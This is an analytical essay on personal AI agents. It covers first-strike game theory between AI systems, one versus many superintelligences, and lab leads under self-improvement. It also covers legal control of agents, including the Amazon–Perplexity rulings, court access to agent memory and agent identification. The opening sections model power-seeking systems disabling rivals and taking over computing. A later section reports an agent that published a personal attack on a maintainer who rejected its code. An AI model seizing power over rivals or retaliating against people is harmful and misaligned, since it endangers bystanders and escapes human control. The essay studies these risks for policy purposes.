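Equal and independent agents could still end up fighting if whoever attacks first usually wins. An attack here means something that disables a rival for good, such as taking over the computers it runs on. Give peace a value of 10 and a successful strike a value of 30. A failed strike, or being struck, is worth −100. An agent whose strike would succeed with probability p should attack if

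30p − 100(1 − p) > 10

This is true when p is above 110/130, or about 85 per cent.

That calculation assumes that waiting is safe. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival will successfully strike while the agent waits, waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12

Attacking is now worthwhile when p is above 88/130, or about 68 per cent. Fear has made the agent more willing to attack, although it is no greedier than before.

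Fear of being attacked can also give an agent a reason to attack. Suppose each of two agents would have a 75 per cent chance of success if it attacked. Neither should attack if it is sure that the other won't. But on these payoffs, either should attack if it thinks the other is more than about 15 per cent likely to do so.

Attacks become more attractive when failure does less harm to the attacker. If the payoff for a failed strike were only −10, an agent with nothing to fear would need just a 50 per cent chance of success. Having many rivals discourages attacks, because an agent that wants to dominate has to defeat all of them. With 17 rivals, even a 99 per cent chance of defeating each one would not be enough, since the chance of defeating them all is 0.99¹⁷, or about 84 per cent. This calculation assumes that the rivals fail independently. If all 17 run on the same model and one flaw disables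 it, the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of defeating them all.

The payoffs are invented, and the model leaves out a lot:

- **Repeated play.** Agents that expect to meet again can punish an attack later and build a reputation for keeping the peace. This does little to deter a strike so decisive that the victim never gets another turn.
- **Alliances.** A victim's allies could retaliate, which would make attacks riskier. Several agents could also join forces to attack.
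- **Verification.** If rivals could inspect one another and see that nobody was preparing to strike, the 20 per cent fear might fall close to zero.

It also assumes that the attacker minds losing. Some lone attackers wouldn't, and the vicious owner in Herd's argument might not either. Most people's agents could never disable every rival, so the calculation applies mainly to governments, leading labs and any AI system that controls a large share of the world's computing power.

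### One superintelligence or many

In a draft called *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether the future would be safer with one superintelligence or many. Suppose each new system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. A single system would then give people a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome, but with many systems, about a tenth would be on humanity's side and could form coalitions to protect it, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many, although they warn that a long war between superintelligences could kill human bystanders.

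Their example works only if the systems are independent. If developers train their models in similar ways, as Demski expects, there might be a 10 per cent chance that nearly every system shares human values and a 90 per cent chance that hardly any does. Many systems would then be little safer than one.

The rest of the draft considers whether a second system could survive an attack by the first. The systems in its model seek power for themselves, so they are not personal agents following a user's wishes. The first attack succeeds if

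A < L + D

A is the time the first system needs to prepare its attack, L is how far the second system lags behind, and D is the time the second needs to prepare its defence. If the attack takes 30 days to prepare and the defence takes three, a second system that is 15 days behind will be ready on day 18, but one that is 60 days behind will be too late.

Raschka put the best open-weight model 93 days behind the leading model. A defender that relied on the open-weight model would be safe only from attacks that took more than three months to prepare. It could survive that lag if a decisive attack required years of building, as Davidson expects, but probably not if the attack required only software.

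Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest making failed attacks worse for the attacker, giving defenders a head start, and keeping each system unsure whether it is ahead. The last suggestion seems to conflict with verification, because an inspection could reveal to the leading system that it can safely attack. Keeping systems unsure makes sense in their model because they assume the systems can't make deals.

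Rivals usually have a reason to reach an agreement, since fighting harms both sides. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational rivals may still fight if they have reasons to bluff about their strength or can't trust each other to keep an agreement. They think both problems would affect superintelligences. So inspections would help most if there were also a way to enforce agreements, such as control over the chips each side needs.

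### Self-improvement and the size of a lead

Zuckerberg concedes that self-improvement could upset the balance. Part of the danger is that a fixed delay matters more as progress speeds up. Suppose a lab is always three months behind the leader. The table shows how far ahead the leader would be in effective computing power, depending on how quickly everyone's doubles.

| Time to double | Leader's advantage |
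|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| 1 week | About 8,000 times |

Copying an innovation within months is quick enough in the first row but useless in the last.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote a related argument from Bostrom. Suppose a system takes nine months to get from human-level ability to a point where its progress speeds up sharply, and three more months to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead would then finish three months before its rival's progress sped up. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model, the speed of this process makes no difference because it is the same for both sides. But that model includes only the time each side needs, not how much stronger the leader has become, so Bostrom's argument seems more realistic here.

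The balance could survive self-improvement. The gains might level off, new chips and power stations would still take time to build, and rivals could copy or steal the improvements. Several labs might also reach self-improvement at about the same time, which Zuckerberg calls the simplest way for a balance to survive. He suggests that the resulting systems could check one another if at least some were benevolent, but he sees no clear reason to expect that they would be.

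Even if that worked, the balance would be between a few labs' systems. Ordinary people's agents would have little part in it unless they received the improvements almost as soon as the labs did.

### Measuring the balance

Anthropic could repeat Project Deal using one model with different amounts of computing power. If people with a free allowance did about as well as those who paid for much more, Meta's auction would matter little. If the gap between them kept growing with spending, the free version would not give people equal strength. Anthropic could also show half the volunteers what a stronger agent got for the same item, to test whether people switch agents once they know what they are losing.

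To test for independence, researchers could give different models the same tasks and count how often they fail together. If two models each make an error in 1 per cent of cases and the errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in about one case in 10,000. If both are wrong in one case in 200, each model will miss half of the other's errors. Researchers could also rerun Vaid's networks with agents from several companies to see whether the cheating still spreads.

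The value of striking first is harder to measure safely, but testers could use simulated networks. They could give an attacker a model three months newer than the defender's and record how long each side needs to prepare. If defenders usually withstood the attacks, even when many shared a flaw, a balance between unequal systems would look much more plausible. Labs would also have to disclose how far ahead their unreleased models are.

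Tracking that lead over time would give the clearest warning about self-improvement. If the leader's capabilities began doubling faster while rivals still took three months to catch up, the balance would be weakening, even if everyone had an agent.

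## Who is legally responsible, and who can switch the agent off?

Other people's agents are one check on a personal AI extension. Its user, its supplier, the host of its computer, the websites it visits and the courts can each stop some or all of what it does. Their power depends on whether a company hosts the agent, the user runs it with a rented model, or the user runs it with an open-weight model.

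| Who | Hosted by a company | Self-run, rented model | Self-run, open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Can pause the agent, disconnect services or leave, through the supplier's controls | Can stop the program, switch off the computer or change the passwords | The same |
| Supplier | Can stop or change the agent at any time | The model company can refuse requests or close the account, but the user can switch to another | Cannot withdraw a copy the user already has |
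| Host of the computer | Can shut the agent down; the host is often the supplier | Can shut down a rented machine; a machine at home has no outside host | The same |
| Websites | Can block the agent or close the user's account | The same, if they can recognize the agent | The same, if they can recognize the agent |
| Courts | Can order the supplier to stop the agent or hand over its records | Can order the user to stop it, or the model company to cut off service | Can order the user to stop it, once somebody has found the user |

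Courts have more power over the last arrangement than the table shows. A court could halt the car sale described earlier by ordering the marketplace to remove the listing or the bank to freeze the payment, whatever model the agent ran on. Hosted agents are much easier to stop, which also makes their users more vulnerable to a shutdown. When the US government restricted access to Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had to disable it for every customer.

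### Amazon and Perplexity

The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* describes a ruling on the power of websites as the first of its kind from a federal appeals court. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent that can shop on Amazon using the customer's login. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the store. Perplexity went ahead, and its agent did not send the label that would have let Amazon recognize and block it.

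Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of customers' accounts while the case continued. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on 4 August.

The opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), depends on what it means to "access" a computer. The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses one without authorization, and the court held that "whoever" means a person or a company, so it doesn't include an AI tool. Comet runs on the customer's computer. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the customer accesses Amazon's computers with the agent's help,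 and that Perplexity does not access them.

The court also noted that the law is mainly criminal, so judges resolve real ambiguities in the defendant's favour. Amazon's reading could have made ordinary shoppers accomplices to a crime. Amazon relied on a 2016 case in which Facebook beat Power Ventures, a company that kept sending messages through its users' Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop. But the judges in that case had assumed, without discussing it, that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers.

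The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, called the conclusion legally and technically right. Perplexity's spokesperson spoke of "the right of internet users to choose whatever AI they want". The court found only that Amazon would probably lose under two anti-hacking laws, on the facts so far, and did not create that right. Judge Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, and wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

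On 10 September the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case, and ten days later Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse. According to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026), a notice told shoppers that an unauthorized agent violated conditions the shoppers themselves had accepted. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says the agent never sees their passwords. Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep agents out. It has its own shopping agent, and in 2025 it earned more than $68 billion from advertising, which depends on people looking at its pages.

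Muse is a harder case than Comet because it runs in Meta's cloud. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether a supplier with more control over its agent could count as the one accessing a website. Someone who runs OpenClaw on a home computer may therefore have a stronger legal position than a Muse user, even if both use their agents to make the same purchase.

Amazon has also amended its lawsuit against Perplexity, which now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from its own servers. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable. By 1 December the judge had narrowed the suit but let the claims about iPhones and iPads proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims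 Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). If the agent on those devices reaches Amazon from Perplexity's servers, the August ruling may not protect it.

### Could people have a right to send an agent?

A shop can usually refuse to deal with a customer's representative, but the customer can usually go to another shop. The Daily Upside's *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?* reports that eBay and Kohl's restrict agents to varying degrees, while Walmart, Shopify and Best Buy welcome them. If agents become popular, shops that exclude them will lose sales, so competition may do much to stop shops from refusing them.

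Competition won't help someone whose only water company or benefits office refuses to deal with agents. The refusal would be especially hard on a disabled person who relied on an agent to fill in forms. The EU's second Payment Services Directive offers a possible model. It requires banks to let authorized companies read a customer's account data or start payments if the customer consents. The companies must identify themselves, and a bank can refuse them only for objective reasons such as suspected fraud. A similar rule could require essential services to deal with agents while leaving ordinary shops free to refuse them.

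### When an agent's memory becomes evidence

An agent's memory may record whom its user met, what they bought and what they considered doing but didn't. A court can demand these records and override a supplier's promise to delete them.

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of how people used ChatGPT to access its articles. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those from conversations that users had deleted. Nobody had accused these users of wrongdoing. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

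An order of this kind covers only what the supplier holds. The supplier of a hosted agent could hold the user's whole history. A model company that rents out its model may hold copies of recent requests, including any memories the agent sent with them. The developer of an open-weight model holds nothing from a user who runs the model at home.

A court can still demand the user's own copy. In American civil cases, each side has to hand over relevant material that it controls, including files on a home computer. Someone who expects a lawsuit also has to stop deleting relevant records. An agent that deleted parts of its memory every night could get its user into serious legal trouble if the user didn't know to turn that off.

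Advice from an agent may also be less confidential than advice from a lawyer. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that lawyer–client privilege did not protect documents that a fraud defendant had prepared with Claude, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to the authorities. On that reasoning, the other side in a case might be able to use what someone told Zuckerberg's superintelligent lawyer as evidence. Other courts may disagree, particularly when a lawyer has told the client to use the AI.

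Users may also be wrong about which records exist. Kim (2026), in *Perplexity AI Misled Comet Users On Privacy, Suit Says*, reports on a proposed class action alleging that Comet sent users' browsing histories to Perplexity even after they had opted out. If this is true, records that users thought didn't exist could turn up in a divorce or an employment dispute.

In criminal cases, American police generally need a warrant to get the contents of someone's messages from a provider. Meta wants labs to go further and help law enforcement identify people who try to misuse AI systems. Under its planned private mode, Meta could still pass on a victim's complaint or details of a suspicious payment. But police would have to get the conversations from the user, and American courts disagree about when a suspect must reveal a passcode.

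### The right to compute

Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, protects people from one of the powers in the table. It covers the private ownership and use of computing resources for lawful purposes. If the state government restricts these in a way that infringes people's rights to property or free expression, the restriction must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Courts seldom uphold restrictions under a test this strict.

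The law most protects people who run open-weight models at home. A general ban on home agents in Montana would probably fail the law's test, but a ban on running a model with expert skills in making pathogens might pass, since preventing an epidemic is a compelling interest. The law doesn't restrict the federal government, or stop Meta from closing an account or Amazon from blocking an agent. Montana's investigation of Muse is consistent with the law because the investigation concerns how a company treats its users and doesn't limit what people do with their own computers.

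### When nobody admits giving the order

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used graphing program Matplotlib, turned down a code change from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun because the project wanted a human contributor who understood the change. The agent looked up his work and personal information and published a post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh, who described the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), had no way of finding out whose agent it was.

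An anonymous person later said they ran the agent, and that they had neither told it to attack Shambaugh nor read the post before it appeared. They had given it a personality file with instructions to hold strong opinions and not back down. The agent used models from several companies, so no single supplier could see everything it did.

If Shambaugh had sued, the operator would have been the most obvious defendant. But defamation requires a false statement of fact, and much of the post was opinion. He would also have had to show fault, and there is no settled rule on how carefully a person must supervise an agent that can publish. Telling an agent never to back down and then letting it post without reviewing what it wrote looks careless. A claim against the model companies would have been harder, because each had supplied only part of the agent's work and the operator had written the instructions.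 The website that hosted the post could have removed it, but American law protects websites from most claims over what their users publish.

Blaming the agent is already a weak legal defense. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay a customer whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to identify the defendant and prove the rest of the case.

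A similar problem arises if an agent buys a $2,000 sofa and its user says they never asked for one. Nearly every US state has adopted a model law under which programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did, so the seller has a good argument that the sale is binding. A human agent might have had to bear the loss. In Riedl and Desai's example, an agent authorized to spend $100 on a delivery spends $150 and owes the $50 difference. Software has no money, so the loss falls on the user, the seller or the supplier.

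A fair rule might depend on the permissions the user set. If they allowed purchases of up to $3,000 without approval, they should probably pay for the sofa or return it on the shop's usual terms. If they set a limit of $500 and the agent ignored it, the supplier should pay. This rule would require a reliable record of what the user allowed, which the supplier shouldn't be able to alter.

Some agents will also keep running after their users lose interest in them or die. A human agent's authority normally ends when they learn that the person they act for has died, but a program on a rented computer keeps working until somebody stops it or nobody pays the bills. Permissions that expired unless the user renewed them every few months would solve most of this problem. They might not be enough for a superintelligent agent, which could earn money and rent computers in other countries. A judge could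 still issue orders against it, but there might be no person or company to carry them out.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

Paying victims afterwards is a poor remedy for serious harm, and it deters only people whom a court can find. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers design agents to refuse illegal orders. They worry about "AI henchmen", loyal agents that will commit crimes for their users. A human employee may refuse a criminal order out of conscience or fear of prison, but a tyrant who replaced officials with obedient agents would no longer face such refusals.

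One proposal is that the law could give AI agents duties without giving them rights or treating them as persons. A court could then ask whether the agent itself broke the law, without first establishing what its user or developer intended. The main concern is agents in government, and the proposal calls for agents in the most powerful roles to demonstrate that they follow the law before anyone deploys them.

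The proposal fills a gap in the idea of loyalty as service to the user "within the law" by building the legal limit into the agent's design. But agents would often have to judge unclear law. For example, Amazon's terms forbid agents from shopping there, and lawyers disagree about whether those terms are enforceable. Obeying every website's terms would give companies great power over the user, but ignoring them all could get the user sued. It would make sense to require agents to refuse to take part in serious crimes, and to have them warn users about contract terms that may not be enforceable.

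Obeying the law also wouldn't prevent all the harm that agents do. MJ Rathbun could have written a cruel but lawful post about Shambaugh. And the owner of an open-weight model could train the refusals out of it.

### Finding the person behind the agent

Riedl and Desai point out that computer scientists have paid little attention to the people an AI agent deals with. Those people need to know whom it represents so that they can decide whether to do business with it and whom to hold responsible. Under agency law, a human agent who hides the principal's identity usually becomes personally bound by the contract. Disclosure matters more with AI agents because software can't be bound by a contract.

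*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier linked to information about it, such as past incidents involving it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adds a way to prove who sent the agent. The method combines three digital credentials that identify the user, identify the agent, and record what the user has authorized the agent to do. In the car sale, the buyer could check that a real person had authorized this agent to sell this car until the end of June.

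A trusted organization could keep the name behind each user's credentials private and release it only under a court order. Shambaugh could then have asked a court to identify the operator, while people who had done nothing wrong stayed anonymous. An attacker could still run an agent without credentials, but websites could refuse to let it open accounts or publish.

Identification would also make it easier to exclude agents. Perplexity's dispute with Amazon was largely about Comet agents not labeling themselves, and Amazon could have used such a label to block them all at once. A law that required agents to identify themselves without limiting when websites could turn them away would considerably strengthen Amazon's position. Legislators should therefore consider identification and access together, at least for essential services.

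### Laws for developers, not for users

The best-known American laws on advanced AI barely address these questions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Both laws focus on catastrophic risks and place their heaviest obligations on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The person who ran MJ Rathbun had no duties under either law, and neither requires companies to report damage to someone's reputation.

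The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. It imposes duties on "deployers", who use AI systems under their own authority, but exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities. Suppliers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. That helps someone who receives a message from an agent, but doesn't tell them whose agent it is.

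The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person could claim compensation from the manufacturer if a defective agent injured them, damaged their property or destroyed their personal data. The directive doesn't cover damage to reputation or purely financial losses, which are the harms a personal agent is most likely to cause. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

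### Rulings and statutes that would settle the main questions

A ruling on a cloud-hosted agent such as Muse would show whether the Perplexity decision protects the kind of agent most people are likely to use. If the court found that the supplier accesses the website, anti-hacking law would give websites a powerful way to stop hosted agents. If it found that the user does, websites would have to rely mainly on contracts and technical blocks. A ruling on Amazon's contract claims against Perplexity may establish how far websites can restrict agents by contract, but only a statute could create a general right to use an agent with a bank, an insurer or a public office.

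The most useful court case on liability would be one in which a user let an agent act on its own and it caused harm the user had not ordered. The court would have to decide how much supervision a reasonable person owes, and whether a supplier shares the blame if its default settings allowed the agent to publish or spend money without approval. Legislatures could settle part of this sooner by requiring agents to have a working stop control, permissions that expire, and a record linking each important action to the permission that allowed it.

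Courts and legislatures also need to settle what stays confidential. Appeals courts could rule on whether privilege covers legal advice from an AI, and legislatures could specify when a court may order a supplier to keep records that its users have deleted. Without such rules, people who want an agent to know everything about them will have to accept that a court may read some of it.
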